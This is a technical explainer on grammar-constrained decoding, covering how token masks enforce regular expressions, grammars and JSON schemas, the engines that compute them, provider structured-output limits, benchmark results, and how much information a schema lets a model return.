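# Grammar-constrained decoding and structured outputs: what they stop a language model from expressing

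## What is a format constraint, and how does a decoder enforce it?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Much of that text now goes to other programs instead of human readers. For example, booking software might pass a customer's email to a model and need back a flight number and a date to write into a database. The software can only use a string it can parse, often in JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields and their values. A format constraint is a rule on which strings the model may output. Developers write these rules in three common notations. A regular expression is a compact pattern, such as `yes|no`. A grammar is a finite set of rules that defines a set of allowed strings, called its language. A schema describes the fields a JSON object must have and the values each may take.

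A language model writes in tokens, which are short strings of bytes that may be a word, a piece of a word or a run of punctuation. Its vocabulary, the fixed list of all its tokens, usually has between 32,000 and 256,000 entries, according to the Guidance project, which grew out of Microsoft's 2023 library for controlling model output. At each step, the network uses all the text so far to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, called the next-token distribution. The decoder then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. The decoder appends the token to the text, and the process repeats until the decoder picks a special stop token.

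The network supplies only the distributions. Ordinary code around it does the picking, and a format constraint can go into that code.

### Four ways to get a format

The simplest way to get output in a given format is to put the schema in the prompt and tell the model to follow it. This makes well-formed output more likely but doesn't rule out any malformed output.

Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the format. This changes the network's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that on the company's own test of complex schemas, the older gpt-4-0613 scored under 40%, while gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which had been trained on complicated schemas, scored 93%. Because these are different models, we can't attribute the whole difference to the schema training. Geng and colleagues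 (2023), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning*, object that fine-tuning requires a separate expensive pipeline and new data for every task.

A third method runs a parser over the finished output and calls the model again if the parser rejects it. Failures are probably not independent, since a model that fails on a schema once is likely to fail on it again. Three attempts in a row will therefore probably all fail more often than the three times in 10,000 that a 93% success rate would give if failures were independent. The caller also pays for every attempt, and the number of attempts has no fixed limit.

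Constrained decoding, the fourth method, checks the format at every step of generation. Before the decoder picks each token, software called a grammar engine finds the tokens that would break the format constraint and sets their probability to zero. This raised the same gpt-4o-2024-08-06's score on OpenAI's test from 93% to 100%. Of the four methods, only this one guarantees that every finished output has a valid format, whatever the prompt. A length limit can still cut an object off partway, and OpenAI warns that the values inside a valid object can be wrong.

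Guidance describes a method between the last two, which shows how similar they are. The engine draws a token and tests it against the parser. If the token fails, the engine sets its probability to zero and draws again. The loop ends with a valid token, and each valid token is exactly as likely as it would be if the engine had removed all the invalid ones first. The loop can be slow, because in the worst case it goes through the entire vocabulary while the network sits idle.

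Geng and colleagues trace the idea of constraining a decoder to work by Tromble and Eisner in 2006. By 2021 researchers had applied it to code generation and to deciding which entity a name in a text refers to. Those systems mostly relied on automata or lookup trees that took considerable engineering to build. In May 2023 Geng and colleagues proposed a general method in which the user writes a grammar and an incremental parser lists the permitted next tokens. Any model that exposes its next-token distribution can use the list without further training. They wrote grammars for 14 language-processing tasks. For one of these, extracting facts from text, the grammar confined the model to 2.7 million entity names from Wikidata, a public database of facts, which is too many to list in a prompt. Two months later Willard and Louf (2023) showed in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*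 how to look up the permitted tokens quickly, and released the method in an open-source library, Outlines.

### From a rule to a list of allowed tokens

For a regular expression, the engine first builds a finite automaton, which has a finite set of states, an alphabet of characters, a table that gives the next state for each state and character, a start state, and a set of accepting states. The automaton for `yes|no` needs five states: the start, one after "y", one after "ye", one after "n", and an accepting state that both words reach with their last letter.

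*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines a state as live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and as dead otherwise. A token is valid if reading its characters in order from the current state leads to a live state.

Willard and Louf illustrate this with a pattern that matches decimal numbers and a toy vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the engine blocks only "A". If the decoder picks ".2", the number can't have another decimal point, so only "42" and "1" are allowed next. If it picks "1" instead, every token except "A" is still allowed. Their contribution was to compute the allowed tokens before generation starts. The engine runs every token through the automaton from every possible state and stores the allowed tokens for each state. During generation, it finds the allowed set with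 one lookup, and the average lookup time does not grow with the vocabulary.

JSON lets a list contain lists to any depth, but a finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can keep count of open brackets only up to a fixed number. Describing such a language requires a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to each other and to themselves. Recognising it requires a pushdown automaton, which is a machine with a stack. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) gives each grammar rule its own small automaton. The machine pushes an entry onto the stack when it enters a rule, then pops that entry when it completes the rule and resumes where it left off. After the text `[[1`, the stack holds two open lists, so `]]` may follow but `]]]` may not.

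The engine compiles a JSON schema into either a regular expression or a context-free grammar. A regular expression is enough for a flat schema with a few fixed fields. OpenAI chose context-free grammars because its customers also write recursive schemas, such as a page element whose children are page elements. In OpenAI's example of an object with a single numeric field, `value`, the token `{` is valid at the start of the output but not after `{"val`. In an example from Guidance, a postal address schema compiles to an opening brace, the literal `"street"`, a colon, a string, a comma, the literal `"city"`, and so on to the closing brace. The string is itself defined by a regular expression, which allows any text in which quotation marks, backslashes and control characters are properly escaped.

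Whatever the notation, the engine has to compute a mask at each step, which is the list of tokens allowed next. Hua, Su and colleagues (2026) define it exactly in *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks*. Let x be the text so far and L the language of the grammar. The mask allows an ordinary token v if there is some continuation y, possibly empty, such that x followed by v followed by y belongs to L. It allows the stop token only if x already belongs to L, which keeps the model from stopping halfway through an object. The condition on ordinary tokens ensures only that the text can still become valid, not that the model is likely to complete it well.

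The engine then sets the logit of every blocked token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into probability zero. In terms of probabilities, with m(v) equal to 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a blocked one:

p′(v) = m(v) · p(v) / Σ m(u) · p(u)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. It is the feasible mass, the total probability the model gives to the tokens the mask allows at this step. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1 and, as Dong and colleagues point out, preserves the proportions among the allowed tokens.

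### One step, worked through

Suppose a customer asks whether a shop takes cards, and the developer has set the constraint `yes|no`. The model's distribution for the first token has five entries in this example, though a real one would have many more, mostly with low probabilities.

| Token | Model's probability | Mask | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | 0.12 | 1 | 0.60 |
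| no | 0.06 | 1 | 0.30 |
| y | 0.015 | 1 | 0.075 |
| n | 0.005 | 1 | 0.025 |

The automaton has no transition for "Sure", so the engine blocks it. The allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.20, and dividing by 0.20 multiplies each of their probabilities by five. The token "yes" is still twice as probable as "no". Greedy decoding would have started with "Sure" but now starts with "yes".

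The mask allows the single letters because each can still begin a permitted word. If sampling picks "y", the automaton moves to its second state and the network runs again on the longer text. The mask then allows only tokens that continue towards "yes", such as "e" or "es". A "y" therefore always becomes "yes", so the total probability of that answer is 0.60 + 0.075 = 0.675. After the full word, the mask allows only the stop token, so a model that would otherwise have written "yes, but only above ten pounds" stops at "yes".

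Rescaling divided the 0.80 probability of "Sure" among the four remaining tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities. It doesn't account for what "Sure" would have led to, which is how it can distort the choice between whole answers.

Unlike fine-tuning, constrained decoding does not change the model's weights. The network computed the same five probabilities it would have computed without the constraint, and the engine altered a copy of them. If the next request has no mask, "Sure" is back at 0.80, so in that sense the model can still do everything it could before.

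A format constraint can affect both surface form and usable capability. Surface form is the way an answer is written, as distinct from its content. Usable capability is the set of tasks a caller can get done through an interface, as distinct from what the model could do without it. For the question about cards, `yes|no` changes mostly surface form. The customer loses some politeness and perhaps a condition about small payments. The same constraint on a request for directions to the station leaves almost no usable capability, although neither the network nor the masking procedure has changed. Whether a format constraint limits what a model is good for therefore depends on which strings the language contains and on what the caller needs.

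### Tokens that straddle the grammar

In the example above, each token was a word or a single letter. Real tokenizers group characters that often occur together in text, regardless of where JSON's units begin and end. For example, Guidance uses the tokenizer of Meta's Llama models to split the line `{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}` into 12 tokens. One of them, `":"`, closes the field name, supplies the colon, and opens the string that holds the value.

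Parsers usually work in two stages. A lexer splits the characters into terminals, the smallest units of the grammar (a number, a bracket, a variable name), and the parser then checks their order. When a single token covers one terminal and part of the next, the engine has to handle a terminal that is not finished yet. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) gives a small example. Terminal B is an "a" followed by one or more b's, and terminal C is an "a" followed by one or more c's. The grammar accepts B and C in strict alternation, starting with B, and the vocabulary is a, b, c, ab, ac and aba.

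At the start, the token "aba" completes a B and opens a second terminal that could become either kind. The engine must allow it, since "abac" is a legal string. On the next step it must block "b", because "abab" is two Bs in a row. An engine that ran the parser only on finished terminals would allow that "b", because the second terminal is still open when it arrives, and the text could then never become valid. Park and colleagues' tool avoids this with a table that lists, for each lexer state and token, every sequence of terminals the token could produce. The engine builds the table once and uses it at every step. By their account, earlier tools either took more than a second per token or needed over half an hour to prepare a grammar. Theirs prepared grammars about 18 times faster on average than a comparable predecessor and computed each mask in 5 to 32 milliseconds.

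The same string can also be split into tokens in several ways. Geng and colleagues mention `[[[`, which a tokenizer may store as one token, as two, or as three single brackets. Their early system turned the grammar into rules over tokens, so it ran into this ambiguity. They avoided it by putting spaces between the brackets, a fix they called unprincipled. Current engines define validity over characters or bytes, so they accept every tokenization of a legal string. This is why "y" was allowed alongside "yes" in the worked example. It also means a model can always complete a legal string it has started. According to Guidance, vocabularies include every single byte as a token, so the model can produce any legal continuation one byte at a time if necessary.

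### Keeping the mask cheap

Testing every token in a 128,000-token vocabulary one by one at each step would slow generation badly. However, the CPU can build the mask while the GPU computes the next distribution, and a mask finished in that time adds almost no delay. Guidance puts the time available at 0.1 to 10 milliseconds, depending on the model and on how many requests the server handles at once.

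Outlines meets the target for regular expressions with its stored lists. This doesn't work for grammars with nesting, because the stack can grow without limit and it is impossible to store a list for every possible stack. XGrammar uses the fact that most tokens can be checked without looking at the whole stack. For example, an ordinary word inside a quoted string is valid whatever surrounds the string. Only tokens that run past the end of the current rule, like the `]]]` above, require checking further down the stack. XGrammar therefore checks the first kind in advance and leaves the second for generation time. With Llama 3.1 and a general JSON grammar, 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens were of the second kind. A further pass that works out what text can follow each rule cut that to 120.

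LLGuidance, the engine that came out of the Guidance project, stores much less in advance and relies on fast checking. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same opening bytes share a branch. If the constraint allows only digits, rejecting "a" also rules out "ab", "an", "and" and "ant". A fast lexer handles nearly all the checks, and the full parser is needed for 0.1% to 1% of them. The project reports about 50 microseconds per mask on MaskBench, a collection of difficult JSON schemas.

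When a program lets a model call tools, each request may come with its own set of dozens or hundreds of tools, each with its own schema, so preparing one large grammar in advance is wasteful. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe an engine that prepares masks only for the states that generation reaches and reuses pieces that different grammars share. The engine also switches constraints mid-answer. The model writes freely until it produces a tag such as `<function=get_weather>`, then must follow the schema for that tool's arguments until they are complete, after which it writes freely again. They report that the engine compiles tool-calling grammars more than six times as fast as earlier engines.

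The largest recent reduction in time per token comes from *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Its method works out in advance which parser stacks would accept each token, rather than testing tokens against the current stack. The paper proves that, for any one token, the acceptable combinations of lexer state and stack form a regular language, so a finite automaton can recognise them. The method merges the automata for all tokens into one, which reads the stack once and ends in a state that points to a finished mask. With Llama 3's vocabulary, this took about 2.4 microseconds per token for Java, compared with 1,352 for LLGuidance and about 310,000 for XGrammar. For JSON schemas, the figures were 2.3, 73 and about 26,000.

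Those XGrammar numbers seem inconsistent with its designers' claim of near-zero overhead, but the two teams ran different tests. XGrammar's designers used a general JSON grammar, while the other team used a thousand assorted schemas from MaskBench. Guidance's developers also found rival libraries far slower on that benchmark, and they attribute part of the gap to a few very hard schemas that raise the average. For JSON, the newest gain matters less than the ratio suggests, since 73 microseconds already fits within the allowance. It matters more for programming languages, small models and busy servers. The newest method also needs around half a minute of preparation per JSON schema, and for SQL it needs 78 minutes and 255 gigabytes of memory. It covers only deterministic grammars, in which the parser never has to choose between two readings, though most programming languages and JSON schemas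 qualify.

All these engines assume that the rules are fixed before the model writes the text they apply to. But when a model writes code, the rules can change partway through, because each variable it declares adds a name that later lines may use. Hua and colleagues' engine can add rules during generation, though it cannot remove them. A new rule can change how the text already written parses, and the simple solution is to parse it all again from the beginning. Their engine instead keeps the old parsing state and adds only what the new rule makes possible, which reduced the median delay per update by a factor of about 11.

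There is only one correct mask for a given grammar and text, so this engineering should not affect what a model can express. But engines sometimes get the mask wrong. Park and colleagues found existing tools that blocked tokens the grammar allows. When the stack-classification team ran five engines on a thousand real SQL files, Formatron handled only about 67% correctly, apparently because it would not accept a renamed column. LLGuidance rejected the Go grammar as too complex. Most other results were above 99%. When an engine wrongly blocks a token, the model writes a different valid string instead, so no malformed output reveals the error.

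## What do commercial interfaces and open libraries guarantee?

Most developers never deal with a grammar engine directly. They send a schema with their prompt to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose servers do the masking and return a JSON object. OpenAI promises in its developer guide, *Structured outputs*, that the model won't omit a required field or make up a value outside a fixed list. Anthropic promises in its own *Structured outputs* guide that callers won't need retries for schema violations. Both companies attach conditions that limit how far callers can rely on these promises.

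### Which schemas the providers accept

JSON Schema is a public specification with many keywords. For example, `minimum` sets a lower bound on a number, `pattern` requires a string to match a regular expression, and `enum` lists the values a field may take. None of the three providers supports the whole specification. The table compares OpenAI's rules as of August 2026 with those of Anthropic and Google's *Structured outputs* as of October 2026.

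| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional fields | None, but a required field may allow null | Up to 24 per request | Yes |
| Bounds on numbers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bounds on list length | Yes | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Regular expressions for strings | Yes | Simple ones | Not listed |
| Fields the schema doesn't name | Never | Never | If the schema allows them |
| Published size limits | 5,000 properties, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 enum values, 120,000 characters of names and values | 20 strict tools, 16 fields with more than one type, 180 seconds to compile | No figures |

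Anthropic also rejects recursive schemas, which OpenAI accepts, such as a page element whose children are page elements. It limits schema complexity because of the computation needed to compile a grammar. According to Anthropic, each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space, and fields with several possible types are worse. The limits apply to all strict schemas in a request combined, so four tools with six optional fields each reach the limit on optional fields. A request within the published limits can still fail because Anthropic also has internal limits on the size of the compiled grammar.

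These limits change. A question on OpenAI's developer forum, *Measuring Maximum Depth and Object Properties in Structured Outputs*, quotes older limits of 100 properties and five levels of nesting. Google warns only that it may reject very large or deeply nested schemas. A developer complains in *Please document allowed schema complexity* that this leaves callers to find the limit by trial and error. The developer's schema worked with OpenAI's models and with Google's open model Gemma run locally on llama.cpp, but not with Gemma through Google's interface. This is one person's report, but it suggests that the limit came from the interface, not the model.

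If an interface doesn't support a keyword such as `minimum`, a developer can delete it from the schema and check the number afterwards, so the model can express more than the developer wanted. Some of Anthropic's programming libraries do this automatically, rewriting the schema before they send it and validating the response when it arrives. But if a schema exceeds the size limit, the caller gets an error and no answer.

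### Tool arguments and custom grammars

A model calls a tool by naming a function in the caller's software and supplying its arguments. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting, `strict: true`, that masks tokens so that the arguments match the tool's schema. Anthropic suggests reserving it for tools where a malformed argument would cause serious problems, because strict tools count towards the limits above. Google guarantees that the final response matches the schema, though Gemini 3 models can combine this guarantee with function calls and web search.

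OpenAI's *Function calling* distinguishes function tools, which take JSON arguments, from custom tools, which take plain text. A developer can constrain the text a custom tool takes with a regular expression or with a grammar in the notation of Lark, a Python parsing library. The *custom tool* page in the documentation for LangChain, a popular library for building on language models, gives a grammar that allows only whole numbers joined by plus and multiplication signs. Under this grammar, a model cannot ask for a square root. To work out three cubed, it can submit `3 * 3 * 3` but not `3 ** 3`, although Python would accept both.

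### Open serving software

Developers who run open models themselves use serving software such as vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp. vLLM and SGLang use a separate engine, such as XGrammar, for masking, while llama.cpp has its own grammar module. Hugging Face's server, Text Generation Inference, uses Outlines to compile JSON schemas and regular expressions, according to Hugging Face's *Guidance* page (unrelated to the engine of that name). The constraints a server can enforce therefore depend largely on its engine.

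The open engines also give the operator more control. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* lists building blocks that include fixed strings, JSON schemas, grammars, regular expressions and unrestricted text. The operator can combine them in sequence, offer them as alternatives, or start one at a trigger, such as the tool-call tags described earlier. No provider limits schema size, but the operator also has no one to check that the engine handles a given schema correctly.

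### Which tokens the mask covers

Many current models generate hidden reasoning tokens before the visible answer. If the mask covered these tokens too, a `yes|no` constraint would prevent the model from reasoning before it answers.

Anthropic's grammar applies only to Claude's direct output, not to thinking, tool calls or tool results, and the engine resets the grammar between these parts of a response. Tool calls are constrained only when their own strict setting is on. OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models probably work the same way, since a mask over the thinking tokens would force them into JSON too, but this is an inference from how such models work. On a self-hosted server, the operator decides what the grammar covers. XGrammar lets the operator require either free text followed by a JSON object or a JSON object from the first token.

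Anthropic's exemption applies to thinking in its own channel. The company warns that a request may end in a refusal if the schema has a visible field asking for step-by-step reasoning, and it recommends asking for a short explanation instead. Field order also matters, because a model can only use reasoning it has already written. OpenAI keeps the schema's order, but Anthropic moves required fields ahead of optional ones, so an optional `explanation` field would come after a required `answer` even if the developer listed it first.

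A structured mode can also change the prompt as well as apply a mask. Anthropic adds a system prompt that explains the expected format, so an experiment that compares Claude's structured mode with an ordinary prompt varies both the prompt and the decoding method.

### Where the guarantee stops

A schema for flight bookings has no place for a refusal, so the providers let refusals bypass it. OpenAI returns them in a separate `refusal` field, introduced with structured outputs in 2024. Anthropic sets the stop reason to `refusal` and lets the refusal message override the schema. The request still returns a success status code, so a program that checks only for errors will try to parse the refusal as data. Both providers make this exception for safety refusals, so when the model lacks the answer, its output must still follow the schema.

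When the token limit cuts an object off, Anthropic reports `max_tokens` in the response and OpenAI reports `length` or `incomplete`. OpenAI describes an extreme case in JSON mode, an older feature that enforces valid JSON but no particular schema. If the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, the model may write whitespace until it reaches the limit, without ever starting the object. The mask allows this because whitespace is legal before a JSON object. OpenAI's content filter can also stop a response partway.

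Those failures all come with a signal, but one of Anthropic's exceptions does not. Anthropic does not guarantee the capitalisation of values in a closed field, which is a field limited to a fixed list of values. If the list contains "Conversation topic 3", the model may return "Conversation Topic 3", and the response finishes normally with no error. Software that compares strings exactly will fail to recognise the value. Anthropic advises ignoring case when comparing values.

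Values that fit the schema can also be wrong, and all the providers leave checking them to the caller. Google tells developers to validate values in their own application. OpenAI warns that the model may make things up when the input is unrelated to the schema.

### How many real schemas work: JSONSchemaBench

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, January 2025) is the most thorough test of what engines support. It collected 9,558 schemas from public code repositories, function-calling datasets and configuration files, and ran six engines on most of them. It counted how many schemas each engine accepted, and for how many of those the engine then produced a valid object. The open engines used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, with one attempt per schema and limits of 40 seconds for compiling and 40 for generating. The table gives the percentage of schemas for which each engine produced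 a valid object.

| Schemas | No mask | Guidance | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Outlines | OpenAI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 95 | 89 | 86 |
| GitHub, easy | 65 | 86 | 75 | 79 | 59 | 29 | 7 |
| GitHub, medium | 38 | 69 | 57 | 52 | 29 | 12 | under 1 |
| Kubernetes settings | 56 | 91 | 76 | 7 | 57 | 21 | under 1 |
| GitHub, hard | 13 | 41 | 39 | 28 | 3 | 9 | under 1 |

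The choice of engine makes little difference for simple function calls. On medium GitHub schemas, OpenAI did worse than a tiny model with no mask because it accepted only 13% of them. When OpenAI accepted a schema, the output was valid at least 92% of the time in every collection shown here. The open engines accepted more schemas but sometimes failed after accepting them. XGrammar, for example, accepted 69% of the hard GitHub schemas and produced a valid object for 41% of those. Some failures were timeouts, especially for Outlines, which could take up to ten minutes on schemas with certain common keywords.

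Geng and colleagues also ran the open engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with valid and invalid objects. An engine is under-constrained if it lets through an invalid object and over-constrained if it blocks a valid one. XGrammar was under-constrained in 38 of the suite's 45 categories, and Guidance in 1. XGrammar rarely rejected a schema. It accepted schemas that it only partly enforced, leaving the rest to the model. llama.cpp was over-constrained in 18 categories, Outlines in 16, Guidance in 7 and XGrammar in 5.

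Over-constraint is the more serious fault if the concern is what a format constraint stops a model from expressing. An ordinary validator will catch invalid objects from an under-constrained engine, but it can't detect that an over-constrained engine blocked a valid answer.

The benchmark has a conflict of interest. Guidance ranked first, but the Guidance project hosts the benchmark, and most of the benchmark's authors work at Microsoft, where Guidance began. The test-suite counts deserve more trust than the overall ranking because the maintainers of JSON Schema wrote those cases to test validators, not to compare these engines. Still, the counts are not fully independent, since Julian Berman, who maintains the suite, is also one of the benchmark's authors.

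The figures for commercial interfaces are also out of date. OpenAI's size limits have grown, and Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announces JSON Schema support for all actively supported Gemini models. Anthropic is not in the benchmark because the beta of its structured outputs dates from November 2025.

JSONSchemaBench also tests speed and accuracy on a smaller scale. Guidance took 6 to 9 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 to 17 for the same model without a mask, because it skips the network wherever the schema allows only one continuation. Outlines took a median of 3.5 to 8 seconds to compile each schema before it could start. The accuracy tests used Llama 3.1 8B on three reasoning tasks, with a schema that put a `reasoning` field before the `answer` field. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model scored 80.1% without a mask and between 81.6% and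 83.8% with one. On the other two tasks, the effect ranged from no change to a gain of about three points, depending on the engine. These results come from one small model on tasks with a very simple schema that left room to reason before answering.

### Large schemas and long documents: ExtractBench

JSONSchemaBench mostly measures whether an object is valid, and newer benchmarks also check its contents. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores the accuracy of values as well as compliance with the schema. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) at Contextual AI compared the providers' structured modes with ordinary prompting on the same documents. They paired 35 PDFs with five schemas and had people fill in the correct answers. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google attempted every document, first with the schema in the prompt and then in structured mode,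 which made 210 extractions with each method.

With structured mode, the number of extractions that gave valid JSON matching the schema fell from 107 of 210 to 77. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that structured modes are not yet a reliable substitute for prompting when schemas are large or deeply nested. A breakdown of correct fields by document type shows where the loss came from.

| Documents | Fields in schema | Correct fields, prompted | Correct fields, structured mode |
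|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 13 | 439 of 780 | 423 |
| Research papers | 16 | 120 of 576 | 141 |
| Sports results | 12 | 45 of 360 | 44 |
| Résumés | 31 | 240 of 1,302 | 0 |
| Company financial filings | 369 | 0 of 15,498 | 0 |

The structured-mode counts are sums of the scores for each model, which come to 24.5% for research papers and 12.2% for sports results. The paper prints totals of 14.7% and 7.3%, which don't match its rows.

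All three providers rejected the résumé schema, which accounts for 26 of the 30 lost valid outputs. Excluding résumés, the models got 604 fields right with prompting and 608 in structured mode. The overall decline therefore reflects which schemas the interfaces accept, and is little evidence about whether masking makes answers worse. The résumé schema has 31 scored fields and four levels of nesting, which is probably well within OpenAI's published limits, so a developer could not have predicted the rejection from them.

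Individual models changed much more than the even total suggests. On research papers, GPT-5.2 went from 6 correct fields out of 96 with prompting to 49 in structured mode, and GPT-5 went from none to 31. With prompting, both had often returned an empty response. The two Claude models fell from 63 correct fields between them to none, and in structured mode they produced valid output only for sports results. They scored zero on credit agreements in both modes because the documents exceeded Anthropic's limit of 100 pages per PDF.

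One result does look like a loss of accuracy. GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that keeping track of the grammar may compete with the model's attention to the document. That is hard to reconcile with how constrained decoding works, since the engine runs outside the network and uses none of its capacity. The drop is also only 22 fields, and an invalid output scores zero on all 13 fields of a document, so two invalid outputs would be enough to explain it. Of the other three models that could read the agreements, two improved and one declined, all by less than four points.

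No model produced a valid object for the 369-field financial schema, either with prompting or with constrained decoding. With prompting, the failures included stray commas and empty responses. Constrained decoding should have prevented the commas, at least where the provider accepted the schema. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that it didn't help because the compiled grammar was too large for the providers or the models ran out of output tokens. A correct answer takes about 24,400 tokens, and a model running short of tokens can't close the object early, because the mask requires every mandatory field first. Newer models may manage the length, but they would still need an interface that accepts the schema. For overly complex schemas, Anthropic recommends making optional fields required, flattening nested objects, or splitting the work across several requests.

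## How much can a schema let through if a field holds free text or code?

Two schemas of the same length can differ greatly in how much they let a model express. One might allow only "yes" or "no", while another allows any text. A simple measure is the number of different objects a schema allows, counted after the caller's software has parsed them. If there are N such objects, one call conveys at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two options.

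### Counting the possible answers

Suppose a shop uses a model to process support tickets. The schema has three required fields: a category with eight possible values, a true/false flag for urgent tickets, and a refund from 0 to 999 whole dollars. This allows 8 × 2 × 1,000 = 16,000 different objects, so each call can return at most log₂ 16,000, or just under 14, bits of information about a ticket, even if the customer wrote ten pages.

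The count covers parsed objects because JSON lets a model write the same object in many ways, such as with extra spaces between fields. The parser discards those differences, so software that uses only the parsed values never receives them.

Suppose the developer adds a 200-character note that can use 64 symbols (upper-case and lower-case letters, digits, the space and the full stop). Each character adds 6 bits, so the note raises the ceiling by 1,200 bits, to about 1,214. Allowing shorter notes too would add only about 0.02 bits.

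A model's answers usually carry much less information than the ceiling. The average information in an answer can't exceed the entropy, H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), where p(v) is how often the object v occurs. Suppose the eight categories are equally common, one ticket in ten is urgent, and nine refunds in ten are zero, with the rest spread evenly over the other amounts. The three fields then have entropies of 3, 0.47 and 1.47 bits, so an answer carries at most about 5 bits on average, compared with the ceiling of 14. The note also usually carries much less than its ceiling. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter, which would give about 200 bits for a 200-character note.

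Entropy is also only an upper limit on how much the output reveals about the ticket. A model that picked values at random with the right frequencies would have the same entropy, but its output would reveal nothing about the ticket. Bits don't measure usefulness either, since a single flag that helps the shop catch a fraud may be more useful than any note.

A schema can also let through a lot of information without any text field. A list of true/false values with no maximum length can encode any message in binary. A whole number with no upper bound can do the same, and 362 digits would be enough to encode the entire 200-character note, although software that stores numbers in 64 bits would lose most of it. Anthropic's interface enforces neither a maximum list length nor an upper bound on numbers. Even a schema with only true/false fields can carry 5,000 bits under OpenAI's limit of 5,000 properties.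 A developer who wants to cap how much information a model can return, perhaps for security, therefore has to bound every field, and the cap applies only to a single call.

### Why a free-text field excludes no content

If a schema has a free-text field with no length limit, it doesn't rule out any essay, proof or set of instructions, because a JSON string can hold any text that a model could have written without a constraint. Encoding the text means putting a backslash before each quotation mark and each backslash, replacing each line break with `\n` and every other control character with its own code, and putting quotation marks around the result. Any JSON parser will turn this string back into the original text.

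The mask doesn't get in the way either, since every token of the escaped text can still lead to a legal string.

The argument shows only which outputs are possible, not how likely the model is to write them or write them well. Escaping also makes text longer, so the answer may reach the token limit sooner. A line break takes two characters instead of one, and some control characters take six.

A free-text field always lets the content through, whatever other fields the schema requires, but it adds to usable capability only if a person or program uses the text. In the support example, the model has to choose one of the eight categories even if none fits, though it can explain the problem in the note. The shop loses nothing if an employee reads the note, but the explanation has no effect if the software acts on the category and the refund and only stores the note.

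A length limit makes the number of possible texts finite. The 200-character note can hold about 35 words of English or 150 bytes of arbitrary data, which is enough for a summary or a web address but not for a contract.

Patterns can be much stricter. A date pattern that requires four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens, allows 100 million strings, or 26.6 bits. Many of those strings aren't real dates, such as those with a month of 13 or a day of 40. A pattern that allowed only real dates would lower the maximum to about 22 bits.

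If a pattern sets no maximum length, how much it restricts the model depends on how fast the number of legal strings grows with length. The pattern `[a-z ]*` allows only lower-case letters and spaces, but each character adds about 4.75 bits and the model can still spell out any message, so the pattern changes only surface form. The pattern `a*` also allows infinitely many strings, so in theory there is no limit to the information it can carry. But the model can choose only how many times to write "a", and conveying 14 bits could take 16,383 letters, so in practice the field does not work as free text.

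### Code inside a JSON string

Escaping loses nothing if the model does it correctly. Correct escaping is hardest with code, which is full of quotation marks, backslashes and line breaks. For this reason Aider, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal, has models return code as plain text. Aider's *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON* (2024) reports a test on 133 Python exercises, with five runs per model and one attempt per exercise. The models returned a whole source file either in a Markdown code block or in a field of a JSON object. One model also did the test in OpenAI's strict mode, which masks tokens. The percentages of exercises solved come from Aider's chart, as given in Willison's blog post of the same name (2024).

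| Model | Markdown | JSON | Strict JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5 | 54.1 | not available |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 | 60.6 | 51.1 | not available |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 60.0 | 59.6 | not available |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 60.8 | 57.6 | 56.9 |

In one escaping error, the May version of GPT-4o was writing a Python program inside JSON, and the program had to print a song lyric containing "There'll". The model put the lyric in single quotation marks, so Python needed a backslash before the apostrophe. JSON needs that backslash doubled, so the correct text was `There\\'ll`. The model left out both backslashes, which kept the JSON valid but gave the Python program a syntax error. A mask for JSON can't prevent this, because the JSON grammar treats the program as plain text.

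Escaping errors don't explain the whole loss, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no syntax errors in either format but succeeded on about 43 fewer of its 665 attempts with JSON. Aider suggests that wrapping code in JSON distracts models from the problem. However, the JSON version also required a function call with a separate field for an explanation, so escaping wasn't the only difference between the two formats. The mask probably didn't cause the loss, since strict mode scored only 0.7 points below ordinary JSON.

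These models are more than two years old, so the size of their losses is a poor guide to how current models perform. Markdown also has an escaping problem, because a row of backticks marks the end of a code block, and a file that contains such a row can end the block early. *LatentMD* (2026) tests for these failures. Some of its prompts include a hint, such as to put more backticks around the outer block than around any block inside it. It uses JSON documents for comparison because their opening and closing brackets differ. OpenAI's custom tools avoid JSON escaping by taking plain text.

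### Code that the caller runs

The number of bits in a code-valued field limits how many different programs the model can send, but not how much each program can do. If the 200-character note allowed a few more symbols for brackets and operators, it could hold a program that prints the first million prime numbers or one that sorts a file the model has never seen.

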